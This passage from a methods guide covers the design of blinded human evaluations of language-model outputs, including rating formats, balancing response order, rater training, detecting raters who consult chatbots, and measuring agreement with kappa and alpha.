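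Scoring outputs separately can produce a different winner from comparing them directly. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected 1-to-7 ratings and direct choices from people for the same 500 pairs. The verdicts differed in about 59% of cases. Most of these disagreements involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other, and the two formats produced opposite winners in only 14% of pairs. Some disagreement is also noise. When the team repeated the direct choices with another person, agreement with the earlier majority was only 63%, even with half credit when one side called a tie.

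Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on ratings and another on direct choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the picked responses by direct choice, those from the choice-trained model gained 11.2 points over the original model, and those from the ratings-trained model gained 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0. That 0.7-point difference is negligible, and the models were small by today's standards, but the choice-trained model's large advantage disappeared when the question changed. A team that trains on pairwise choices should therefore add to its pairwise evaluation at least one question that asks raters to judge each response on its own.

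Rubrics can be less sensitive than a simple preference, even though they look more rigorous. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers evaluate work on 30 legal tasks. For each task, the researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work at three intended levels of quality. They then compared how well pairwise choices and rubric scores recovered the intended order, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Pairwise choices averaged 0.91 and rubric scores 0.15, and the choices took less than half the time.

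This result is strong evidence for pairwise comparison where quality depends on expert judgment. It depends on the particular rubrics and on how the prompts lowered the quality, so it doesn't show that rubrics are useless. If the weaker versions still covered the listed points but explained them badly, the rubric had little chance of detecting the difference. Rubric items are still useful for requirements such as including a warning.

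To find faults, Zouhar and colleagues had translators mark minor and major errors and then give a score from 0 to 100%, with a description for each range. Clearer guidelines and the range descriptions reduced the average gap between two raters' scores from 15.9 points under an earlier protocol to 13.4, although each segment took slightly longer. Showing three translations together rather than one cut the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds and the gap between raters from 20 to 17 points. But raters also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, so they may have saved some of that time by marking less thoroughly. A stronger translation on the same screen also slightly lowered the scores of the others.

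### Single replies and whole conversations

The easiest comparison uses one prompt and one reply from each model. *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) points out that this is cheap but can't show whether a model repeats itself over several turns. Rating a full conversation on a Likert scale can show this, but often fails to distinguish between two models. *ACUTE-EVAL* therefore has raters compare two complete conversations side by side.

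Smith and colleagues tested this method against four others and found no overall winner. Choosing between replies during a live conversation best separated a model trained on dialogue from one that was not. Raters preferred the dialogue-trained model in 93% of conversations, compared with 70% when they read complete conversations afterwards. A nonsensical reply is probably more obvious to the person it answers. When the two models differed in size, raters preferred the larger one 49% of the time with live choices and 56% when comparing complete conversations. The higher figure indicates greater sensitivity only if the larger model was better, as the researchers assumed.

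In the live method, which Bai and colleagues also used, each model continues from turns that the other wrote, so raters may not notice when a model contradicts itself over a long conversation. The opening turns are also mostly greetings, and Smith and colleagues found that win rates in those turns were closer to 50%. A team building a chat product could use single replies for most of the pilot and add a few dozen complete conversations, which will often reveal repetition or forgotten instructions.

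### Assigning the work to raters

In a crossed design, every rater judges every model on every question. Aledhari and colleagues had 47 people rate ten models on 62 questions, which took each person about 60 hours. This design let the team separate the sources of variation in the ratings. The model accounted for 41% of the variation, the question for 14% and the rater for 9%.

The study also had a weakness that a crossed design does not fix. Each participant pasted the questions into the models' websites and collected the answers, so different people rated different answers and may have remembered which model wrote them. Variation between answers is therefore mixed up with variation between raters. A team should generate the outputs once and give every rater the same ones.

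In an incomplete design, each rater judges only part of the material. Daynauth and Mars, for example, gave each person ten comparisons and discarded the work of anyone who did not finish. An incomplete design suits larger studies, but the team has to balance the assignments so that no rater gets mostly easy prompts and no model is judged mostly by lenient raters. Some items also need more than one rater so that the team can measure agreement. In a 30-pair comparison for *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, one reviewer rated each pair, so there is no way to tell from the data how often two reviewers would have agreed.

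A pilot can combine the designs. With 200 prompts and five raters, a fully crossed design needs 1,000 judgments. If all five raters judge the same 40 prompts and divide the other 160 equally, each rater makes 72 judgments, for a total of 360. Researchers can measure agreement on the shared prompts, and the rest add variety. Every rater still sees both models' outputs on every assigned prompt, so a strict rater affects both models equally.

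### A rater form for a pilot run

The form below compares a pilot model with its starting model on single replies. The five-point scale follows the one in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*. The overall question comes first, so that rating the separate axes doesn't influence the answer. Smith and colleagues also required written reasons, which helped explain the results. In the comparison of reply lengths, raters often used words such as "information" and "detailed".

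Raters see a user's request and two responses, A and B, read all three in full, and judge how well each response would serve the person who made the request. They should not count extra length, headings or a confident manner as merits in themselves. They may spend up to five minutes checking facts, but may not use an AI system or discuss the responses with other raters. If they lack the knowledge to judge an item, they skip it and say why. The first question is "Overall, which response would you rather receive?", with the options "A clearly better", "A slightly better", "About the same", "B slightly better" and "B clearly better". If both responses are poor but one is less poor, raters choose that one. They choose "About the same" only if they would not mind which response they received, and then mark the pair as both good, both usable with changes or both poor. They use the same five options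 to judge which response follows the request more closely, including any limits on length or format, which is more accurate, and which has the more suitable tone for this user. The accuracy question also has a "Cannot tell" option, and raters copy any statement they believe is false, marking it "major" if relying on it could cause harm or spoil the user's work and "minor" otherwise. For each response, they then record whether the user could rely on it as it stands, only after small corrections, or not at all. Finally, they must explain in one or two sentences what decided their answer to the first question, quoting the relevant words where they can.

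The software randomizes the order of the two responses for each item. For the main win rate, "slightly" and "clearly" better both count as a win, and "About the same" counts as half a win for each model. The team reports the share of ties next to the win rate, lists skipped items separately, and uses questions 3 to 6 to explain the result. If the team wants a finding from those questions, such as an increase in major errors, to block a larger run, it has to write that condition into the gate before rating begins.

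## Hiding which model wrote what, and testing the blind

Labeling two responses A and B hides the models' names, but raters can still learn the source from a file called "dpo_step_4000" or a message thanking them for "testing our improved model". Before sending anything out, the team should read everything a rater will receive, including the invitation and the address of the web page.

### What to hide, and from whom

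| Information | How it reaches raters | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | A response names its own model or developer | Put the same neutral word in place of the name in both responses |
| Training condition | File names, dates, column order or loading time differ between models | Give each item a random code and show saved text, not live output |
| Scores from judges or other raters | The rating tool or a shared spreadsheet displays them | Give each rater a separate view with no scores |
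| The team's hope | The invitation or instructions mention a new or better model | Ask people to "compare two responses" |

Raters who see a score before giving their own can anchor on it, which pulls their ratings towards it. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) examines this effect. Raters who have all seen the same judge's score may also agree more closely, and the team could mistake that agreement for reliability.

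The labels A and B should apply to one item only. If the new model were "Model K" on every page, a rater who liked its first three answers would already have an opinion of Model K when rating the fourth. Any code that stays with a model from item to item should appear only in the key, the file that links responses to models.

The people who answer raters' questions can also break the blind. Suppose a rater asks whether a very short response is a mistake. Someone who knows it came from the new model might reply that short responses are "expected", which reveals both the source and what the team hopes to see. Whoever answers should either be blinded too or work from written guidance and send every rater the same reply.

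Replacing the model names with codes doesn't fully blind the analyst. If code X wins 70% of comparisons, the analyst will guess that X is the trained model. The analyst should therefore settle all exclusions before anyone calculates a win rate. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) followed this order in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, a study of how people judge chatbots. They reviewed every submission for signs of automation or low effort without knowing its experimental condition, replaced ten participants, and only then analysed the outcomes.

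### Balancing the order

People can favour a position on the screen regardless of what appears there. In a survey for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people made 128,151 choices between two policy proposals and picked the first one 55.8% of the time. This didn't distort the survey's conclusions because each policy feature appeared equally often in both positions.

Suppose raters of model outputs had the same leaning and the two models were equally good. If the new model were always response A, its win rate would be 55.8%. If the software flipped a coin for each of 200 pairs, it might put the new model first 110 times, and the model's expected win rate would be 50.6%. Assigning exactly 100 pairs to each order removes this advantage. The team should also balance the order within each rater's share of the pairs, since raters may differ in how strongly they favour one side.

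The size and direction of the effect of response order are hard to predict. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The annotators may have favoured the response they read last, but stronger models may also have written more of the second responses, and the researchers could rule out neither. In the data for *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which did have a random order, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time.

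Language models used as judges can favour either the first or the second response they see. The three in that study all favoured the second, one of them in over 60% of comparisons. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for such judges, the models chose the first position in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second in both orders in 4.2%. CIP's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports that using neutral codes instead of A and B reduced the bias. Because the bias varies this much, no fixed correction will work for every evaluation, so the team has to balance the order of the responses.

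A team can show a language model each pair in both orders, but a human rater would probably remember the pair, so the team can divide the orders between raters instead. If five raters judge the same 40 prompts, for example, two or three should see each order.

Balancing stops position from favouring one model, but it doesn't recover careless judgments. If raters click A without reading in one comparison out of ten, a true win rate of 70% will appear as 68%. The team should report the new model's win rate separately for each position. A model that wins 62% of the time as A and 52% as B averages 57%, with a position effect of five points in each direction.

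### When to open the key

The colleague who keeps the key should have no other part in the evaluation. Once the ratings and exclusions are final, the analyst calculates the win rate for models X and Y. Before opening the key, the team writes down what it will do if X is the new model and what it will do if Y is. This makes it harder for the team to look for flaws in the study only when it dislikes the result.

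Nobody should revise a rating after learning which model wrote the output. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, had 261 people rate the author of a text, told them that AI had written or edited a certain share of it, and asked them to rate the author again. Ratings of the author's trustworthiness and competence generally fell, though opinions of the text itself might have changed less.

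If a rater reports a response that is dangerous or cut off partway, the key holder can investigate it without telling the raters or the analyst which model wrote it. If the key leaks during rating, the team should set the affected ratings aside and collect new ones from other people rather than rely on a statistical adjustment. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no analytical technique reliably corrects this kind of bias afterwards.

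### How far labels move ratings

Haverals and Martin (2026) ran the experiment closest in format to a model comparison, reported in *The Human-Authorship Halo*. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. The 556 participants chose which of the two versions better matched the intended style. People who saw no labels chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time, compared with 47.8% for those who saw true labels and 61.5% for those who saw swapped labels.

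Because the texts were the same in all three groups, the 13.7-point difference between true and false labels is good evidence that labels can change side-by-side choices. True labels turned GPT-4's modest lead into a result slightly below 50%. The 13 language models that did the same task shifted by 34.3 points, so automated judges need blinding too.

The effect may differ in size when raters compare two checkpoints. Many people have feelings about human and machine writing, but few outside the team will have any about "step 2000" and "step 4000". A developer who has spent a month on the later checkpoint probably does, and is also the person most likely to know what the labels mean.

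Morabito and colleagues tested a label closer to "old" and "new". Each of their 162 participants used one of six GPT or Claude models after reading a page that described either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. Before using it, people who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a weaker one, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. The difference was 0.43 on a scale of usefulness and ease of use.

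After three tasks, both groups had revised their opinions towards the model's real ability. The paper concludes that the gap never fully closed, but its main text gives no statistical test of the gap that remained. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that descriptions create expectations than that those expectations last once people use the model. Participants also gave a general impression of one model rather than comparing two outputs. A page listing a model's name, release year and capability scores is a much stronger cue than a stray file name.

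The descriptions also changed what people typed. When the task was to invent funny acronyms, people who expected a stronger model sent more and shorter messages than those who expected a weaker one. In an evaluation based on live conversation, a visible label could therefore change the prompts each model receives, and hiding the names only on the final rating page would not prevent this.

Not every study finds that authorship labels affect ratings. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed people a story of about 200 words written by Claude and credited it to a human author, to Claude or to nobody. Among the 254 people in the analysis, the label made no significant difference to ratings of creativity, enjoyment, originality or willingness to recommend the story. The researchers excluded the 14% of participants who could not recall the label correctly, so forgetting it doesn't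 explain the result.

This null result is compatible with a small effect. Averaged over the four questions, stories scored 4.72 out of 7 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label, a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations in the same direction as Haverals and Martin's result. The study was large enough to detect medium effects but not one that small. But stories with no label scored lowest, at 4.37, which would not happen if readers simply penalized AI writing.

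The format may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Todasco and Cesare had each person rate a single story, whereas Haverals and Martin put two labels side by side and made people choose. A slight leaning can decide a close choice but barely change a seven-point rating. Averages can also hide opposite leanings. In the story study, people with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend a story with the human label, while people who liked AI showed no such difference. One or two strong opinions hardly affect the average across hundreds of participants, but they might in a panel of five.

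### Evidence from clinical trials

None of these experiments compared two versions of one model with and without labels. Clinical researchers have made the equivalent comparison many times, by having two assessors judge the same patients when only one knew who had received the treatment. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined 21 such trials, mostly with subjective outcomes such as whether a wound had healed.

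For each trial they calculated the odds ratio (the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds without it) separately for blinded and non-blinded assessors. They then divided the non-blinded assessors' ratio by the blinded assessors' ratio. The result was 0.64 on average, with an interval from 0.43 to 0.96, so knowing the treatment made it look more effective. At that average, if blinded assessors found that a treatment halved the odds of failure, non-blinded assessors would find that it cut them by about two thirds (0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32).

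Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of assessments, and reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed this bias. In a comparison of 200 pairs of model outputs, 3% is six pairs, and turning six losses into wins raises the win rate by three points. A developer who agrees with the blind raters most of the time could therefore still change the outcome of a close comparison.

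*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2020), a later and larger study, examined 1,153 trials and found no average bias. Where observers judged subjective outcomes, the ratio of treatment effects in trials without blinded observers to those in trials with them was 1.01 (interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no exaggeration.

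The 2012 study compared two assessments of the same patients, while the 2020 study compared separate trials, which may have differed in more than blinding. For example, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of properly concealing which treatment the next patient would receive. Moustgaard and colleagues adjusted for this and several other differences, but acknowledged that some confounding could remain. Hróbjartsson, in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, argues that comparisons within one trial are more reliable because the patients and the outcome are the same.

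Analysing objective and subjective outcomes together can also hide a bias. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of earlier research, found a negligible effect in studies that combined them, but exaggerated benefits in studies of subjective outcomes alone. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because the 2020 null result also concerned subjective outcomes.

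Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies of the question. Comparisons within trials gave a combined ratio of 0.86 (interval 0.81 to 0.92). This is probably the best single estimate of how knowing the source affects an assessor's subjective judgments, and the effect is much smaller than the 2012 figure.

Moustgaard and colleagues recommended blinding despite their null result, and blinding is easier to justify for model outputs. Blinding a surgical trial can require separate staff and altered photographs, whereas rating software can hide a model's name with almost no effort, so even a small expected bias is enough reason to do it.

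### Recognising a model by its style

Raters can recognise a model's writing even when its name is perfectly hidden. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which model had written it, without providing samples for comparison or a list of candidates. Two of the models named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For eight other developers, accuracy was at most 35%, and the language models usually mistook the writing of Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's.

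The texts therefore contain enough information to identify some developers, though human raters may not notice it. Teams also have another reason to forbid raters from using AI systems, since a rater could paste in a response and ask who wrote it. Some of the experts in GDPval, OpenAI's evaluation on professional tasks, recognised models unaided.

Knowing Claude's style doesn't help a rater tell apart two checkpoints from the same Claude training run, because they share most of their habits. But preference training can introduce a new habit, such as opening with a compliment or ending with an offer of further help. A rater who sees this habit in 70 pairs will learn to spot it, and may work out that it belongs to the newer model.

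A team can estimate this risk before recruiting raters by giving a language model ten labelled outputs from each checkpoint and asking it to sort a fresh set by checkpoint. If the model does no better than chance, raters probably won't either. If it sorts them well, the outputs contain clues to their source. The team can then ask what those clues are, but it still won't know whether raters will use them.

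The team could then remove the clues, but some of them are part of what it wants to judge. If training taught the model to organise long answers under headings, raters who read plain text will be judging something that users never receive. A reasonable rule is to standardise everything the model did not write, such as the font, page width and loading time, and to leave its words and formatting alone, except for names and signatures that identify it. The team should replace those by a fixed rule, and drop prompts that ask the model who it is.

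Having another language model rewrite both responses in one style would do more harm, because it could change the tone, correct a mistake or add a new one, and raters would then be judging the rewriter's work as well. It might also fail to hide which model wrote each response. Desai and colleagues found that rewriting human text with AI only partly protected its author from identification.

If formatting is the main clue to which model wrote a response, the team can measure its effect by showing the formatted pairs to one group of raters and plain-text versions to another. Suppose the new model wins 66% of the formatted pairs and 57% of the plain-text pairs. Nine points of its win rate then depend on formatting. The formatting may have helped readers, appealed to a general taste for formatted answers or revealed the source. The plain-text figure is also useful if some users will hear the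 responses read aloud.

### Asking raters to guess

The direct way to test the blind is to ask raters which response came from the newer model. Because this question encourages raters to look for clues, the team should ask it only after all the ratings are final, and only of raters who won't take part in later rounds.

Suppose five raters each see 40 of their pairs again and guess the newer model in every one. They get 124 of 200 right, or 62%. The usual 95% interval is

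0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) = 0.62 ± 0.067

or about 55% to 69%. Pure guessing would give 50%, which lies outside the interval, so the raters seem to have had some information.

The total doesn't show which raters found a clue to which model wrote what. Four raters might have guessed 22 of 40 correctly and the fifth 36 of 40, which also makes 124. In that case, the fifth rater has probably found a clue, while the other four are close to chance. The interval formula treats all 200 guesses as independent, so it gives too narrow an interval when raters differ this much. The team should look at each rater's score before interpreting the total.

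A score above 50% also need not mean that anything leaked. Most people expect a newer model to be better, so a rater with no other clue may guess that the better response is the new one. If the new model really is better, many of those guesses will be right. To check for this, the team compares the guesses with the preferences. Suppose raters preferred the new model in 130 of the 200 pairs and the old one in 70, with no ties. Two very different patterns give the same total:

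| Pattern | Correct guesses when the rater preferred the new model | Correct guesses when the rater preferred the old model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters usually guess that the response they prefer is new | 117 of 130 (90%) | 7 of 70 (10%) | 124 of 200 |
| Raters recognise the new model whichever response they prefer | 81 of 130 (62%) | 43 of 70 (61%) | 124 of 200 |

In the second pattern, raters often identify the new model even when they like it less, so they must be using some clue other than its quality. In the first pattern, they could simply be guessing that the model they prefer is the new one. But raters who recognised the new model and favoured it for that reason would produce the same figures, so the first pattern doesn't prove that the blind held.

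Tied pairs can help separate these explanations, since a rater who saw no difference in quality has no preference to guide the guess. But there may be too few ties to settle the matter. If raters guessed correctly on 36 of 60 tied pairs, the rate would be 60%, with an interval from about 48% to 72%. Written reasons are often more informative. For example, "It got the dates right" suggests that the rater guessed from quality, and "the new one always starts by restating the question" suggests that the rater recognized the model.

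In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) found a similar link between beliefs and ratings among 69 readers with a background in machine learning, even though the readers could not reliably tell whether a language model had written or edited a research abstract. The belief may have changed the rating, or a poor impression may have led readers to suspect a language model. When raters compare two checkpoints, mistaken beliefs do less harm than correct ones, because guesses unrelated to the true source make the ratings noisier but favour neither model on average.

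The team's next step depends on how much the result changes without the raters who could tell which model was which. If the new model's win rate is 65% with all raters and 64% without the rater who guessed 36 of 40 correctly, recognition probably made little difference. If it drops to 55%, the team should find the clue, remove it if it came from the file names or the interface, and repeat the comparison with new raters. If the clue is a pattern in the model's writing, new raters will see it too, so the team should publish the guess results alongside the win rate.

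## Choosing, training and monitoring the raters

The choice of raters depends on what the team wants to ask them, because hiding the source of an output doesn't help if the rater can't judge it. Most adults can tell which of two emails is clearer, but few can tell which of two drug doses is safe.

| Raters | What they judge well | Cost | Conflicts of interest and other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
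| Crowdworkers | Clarity, tone and overall preference on everyday requests | Low | Pay per task rewards speed, and few check facts |
| Trained contractors | Tasks with long or detailed instructions | Moderate, plus training time | They depend on the team for work and may learn its tastes |
| Domain experts | Accuracy and usefulness in their field | High | Their professional standards may differ from what users want |
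| The team's own researchers | Whether the instructions and questions make sense | No fee, but expensive time | They want the model to succeed and may recognise its outputs |
| Real users | Whether a response met their own need | Low per vote, but the team needs a working product | Their expectations affect their ratings, and they may miss errors |

Xu and Malkin (2026) paid crowdworkers $15 an hour for *A Penny for Your Prompts*. At that rate, a five-minute comparison costs $1.25 before platform fees. Crowdworkers are inexpensive, but their judgments may be unreliable. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers did text-labelling tasks from 14 published papers and agreed with the papers' original coders less often than language models did, even on the easier tasks. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*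 (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) cites earlier research in which crowdworkers' ratings of summaries did not correlate with experts' ratings.

Crowdworkers are weakest at judging accuracy. Bai and colleagues told theirs that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts. If accuracy matters to the decision, the team should pay experts to judge the responses, at least for prompts in their fields.

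Unlike hired raters, real users know what they wanted. But Morabito and colleagues found that changes in people's opinion of a chatbot after using it had no detectable relation to the quality of the work they produced with it. The changes did depend on whether the chatbot met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it. User votes are therefore useful evidence of satisfaction but weaker evidence of quality.

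The team's researchers should rate some outputs themselves, because this is the quickest way to find an ambiguous question. Their ratings should not count toward the win rate.

### Keeping training labelers out of the evaluation

Labelers who supplied the training data bring habits from that work to evaluation, as well as the preferences they have already taught the model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, reports that labelers put helpfulness first when they produced training data but were asked to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Someone who has applied one set of priorities to thousands of responses may not switch completely to another.

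The held-out labelers, a second group that OpenAI hired to check its result, had no such habits and also preferred InstructGPT. They had not taken the screening test that the training labelers passed, but they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training labelers. Screening was therefore not necessary for consistent ratings, although one group may have had easier comparisons to judge.

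A team can make its evaluation raters more independent by using a different vendor and having someone outside the training project write their instructions. It should also ask candidates whether they have labelled data for the model or its predecessors, since a contractor may work through more than one vendor.

### Training raters and checking their work

Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labelers, and discussed their disagreements before writing instructions for everyone else. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It paid them by the hour, which removes the incentive to rush.

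This procedure only partly suits an evaluation, because raters who learn from the researchers' choices learn the researchers' taste as well as the task. An evaluation team can explain the task with examples that have a defensible right answer, such as a response that breaks a stated word limit, but it should leave matters of taste to the raters. None of the examples should come from the models under test, because raters could learn to recognise those models' styles.

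Once rating starts, calibration items show whether raters apply the instructions the same way. In the summarisation project, 10 to 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool, and the researchers showed raters where they had disagreed. In a blinded evaluation, that feedback should wait until the ratings are final, because raters who see it earlier may adjust their later ratings to match the group.

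Attention checks test whether raters are reading at all. A good check for this task is a pair in which one response answers a completely different request. The team should also record the time spent on each item and set a minimum and a maximum. At 250 words a minute, reading two 400-word responses takes over three minutes, so a verdict after 20 seconds can't rest on a full reading. The maximum should be generous, but it is useful because a rater who leaves an item open for two hours has probably forgotten the first response. The team should use a small trial to set both limits before collecting the real ratings.

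Repeating some items without telling the rater shows whether they give the same verdict twice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for repeated or nearly identical items in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. In 136 of the 683 pairs they found, the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with the same short greeting three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

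Raters should also finish scoring before they discuss anything. When the researchers in the summarisation project judged comparisons separately, they agreed on about 65% of the hardest and 80% of the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it can also let one confident person decide for everyone, and the final figure doesn't show which happened. If the team wants a discussion, it should save each rater's first verdict and calculate the reported agreement from those verdicts.

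### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater can pass every check above by pasting the responses into a chatbot and copying its verdict. The best evidence on how often crowdworkers do this comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, with records of the studies those workers had completed. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1.0% of their 712,930 submissions, and the rate did not rise between December 2022 and February 2026.

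That average is less reassuring for a small panel. The 5% of workers who used assistance most accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. A team that drew five raters at random from such a group would have about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of including at least one of these heavy users, who might supply a fifth of all the verdicts. Workers were also more likely to use assistance on longer and better-paid tasks, and comparisons of model outputs tend to be both.

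Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 whose chat history showed that the study had banned AI. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, which Prolific's optional detector does not examine. The 1% estimate could be too high because everyone sampled used ChatGPT at least weekly, or too low because most also used other AI services that the researchers could not see.

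The platform used to recruit raters matters a great deal. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They suspected that 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk had used a chatbot. Both figures are imprecise, because each platform had only about 50 participants and Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a chatbot, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

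They flagged anyone who both copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted text for every open question, or admitted using AI. Nobody on Prolific admitted using AI, so relying on admissions alone would have missed every case there. Odd open questions also helped. When asked the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected chatbot users said "sphere" or "spherical", while most other people said "round" or "a circle".

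Completion time was a poor guide to chatbot use. Xu and Malkin's suspected users took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no support to the idea that chatbot users finish sooner. Yet researchers often treat speed as a sign. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, a survey of researchers by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), 44 of the 100 who had crowdsourced free text reported seeing chatbot use, and 28 of those 44 cited unusually fast completion as a sign. A minimum completion time will catch careless raters but miss many who consult a chatbot.

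Blocking copy and paste had mixed results. On Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants under this restriction gave irrelevant or one-word answers to open questions, and 14% of submissions lacked the keystroke records the survey normally collected, perhaps because people had disabled its code. Fully automated participants are even harder to catch. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, found that no single check caught all nine of the AI agents they tested, and that written answers best distinguished the agents from people. This is another reason to make raters explain their verdicts in their own words.

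Chatbot use by raters does more harm here than in an ordinary survey, because the evaluation is meant to get an opinion from outside the automated system. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts, some of them with suggestions from a language model. People often adopted the suggestions, and models scored against the resulting labels appeared much more accurate. Raters' use of the same chatbot can also inflate agreement between them, as can leaving a judge's score visible on the screen.

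A team can reduce the risk of raters using AI by telling them why their own opinion matters, logging copy and paste, and asking at the end whether they used AI, with a promise that the answer won't affect payment. It should look at a rater's whole record before excluding them, since a single paste is weak evidence. For an important check, a small group that the team knows and can supervise is probably worth the extra cost.

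### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but two people who flip coins will agree on half of all two-way choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters give the same verdict on 72 of 100 pairs, and each chooses response A half the time. By chance, both would choose A in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and both would choose B in another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.72 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.44, which means the raters achieved 44% of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

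Kappa depends on how the team labels the verdicts. Suppose two raters agree on 72% of pairs and each prefers the new model in 80% of them. If the team records verdicts as "new" and "old", chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and kappa is (0.72 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.13. If it records the same verdicts as A and B, with the new model appearing equally often in each position, kappa can be 0.44. The higher figure measures whether raters agree on which response is better, while the lower one measures whether they agree on which prompts the new model won. Both are legitimate, but readers cannot interpret a kappa unless the report states which labels the team used.

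Kappa in this form compares two raters who judged all the same items. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, even when each has judged only some of the items:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the 100 pairs above, observed disagreement is 0.28 and expected disagreement is about 0.50, so alpha is also about 0.44. Alpha's main advantage is that it can count some disagreements as worse than others. One common version squares the distance between two verdicts. On the five-point scale from "A clearly better" to "B clearly better", a disagreement between adjacent verdicts then counts as 1, and a disagreement between the two extremes counts as 16.

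Agreement between raters also depends on the question they are answering. Two researchers in Xu and Malkin's study read the same survey answers and reached an alpha of 0.72 on whether a chatbot had written them, but only 0.47 on how detailed they were. Averaging agreement over all the questions on a rating form would hide a difference like this.

No single threshold for kappa or alpha suits every study, because agreement depends heavily on the outputs. Gooding and Mansoor describe one pair of summaries in the summarisation data on which votes split 11 to 11, and another on which they went 22 to 0. If two checkpoints produce almost equally good outputs, careful raters will often disagree. A team could raise its agreement figure by choosing easier comparisons.

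### Close supervision or free judgment

Stiennon and colleagues trained labelers to apply the researchers' standards, monitored them throughout and dismissed the weakest. On one subset of comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the labelers may not have predicted the researchers' choices any better than the researchers predicted each other's. Both figures exclude comparisons in which either person had no preference, so a team that counts ties as verdicts should expect lower agreement.

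Across the training data, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Taking the most common verdict of three labelers on the same comparison raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each labeler independently had a 72% chance of being right on every comparison, a majority of three would be right 81% of the time (0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28). The smaller gain suggests that labelers tend to make mistakes on the same comparisons, which also reduces how much each additional rater adds to the sample. The researchers' own inconsistency would limit the gain too.

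Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They read samples of the workers' conversations and kept those who wrote well, on the theory that such people would also judge well. They didn't filter workers on agreement. About 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of the data in the early stage. When the researchers later checked about 320 comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers only 63% of the time. If both options were equally common, 63% agreement would give a kappa of 0.26, and 77% would give 0.54.

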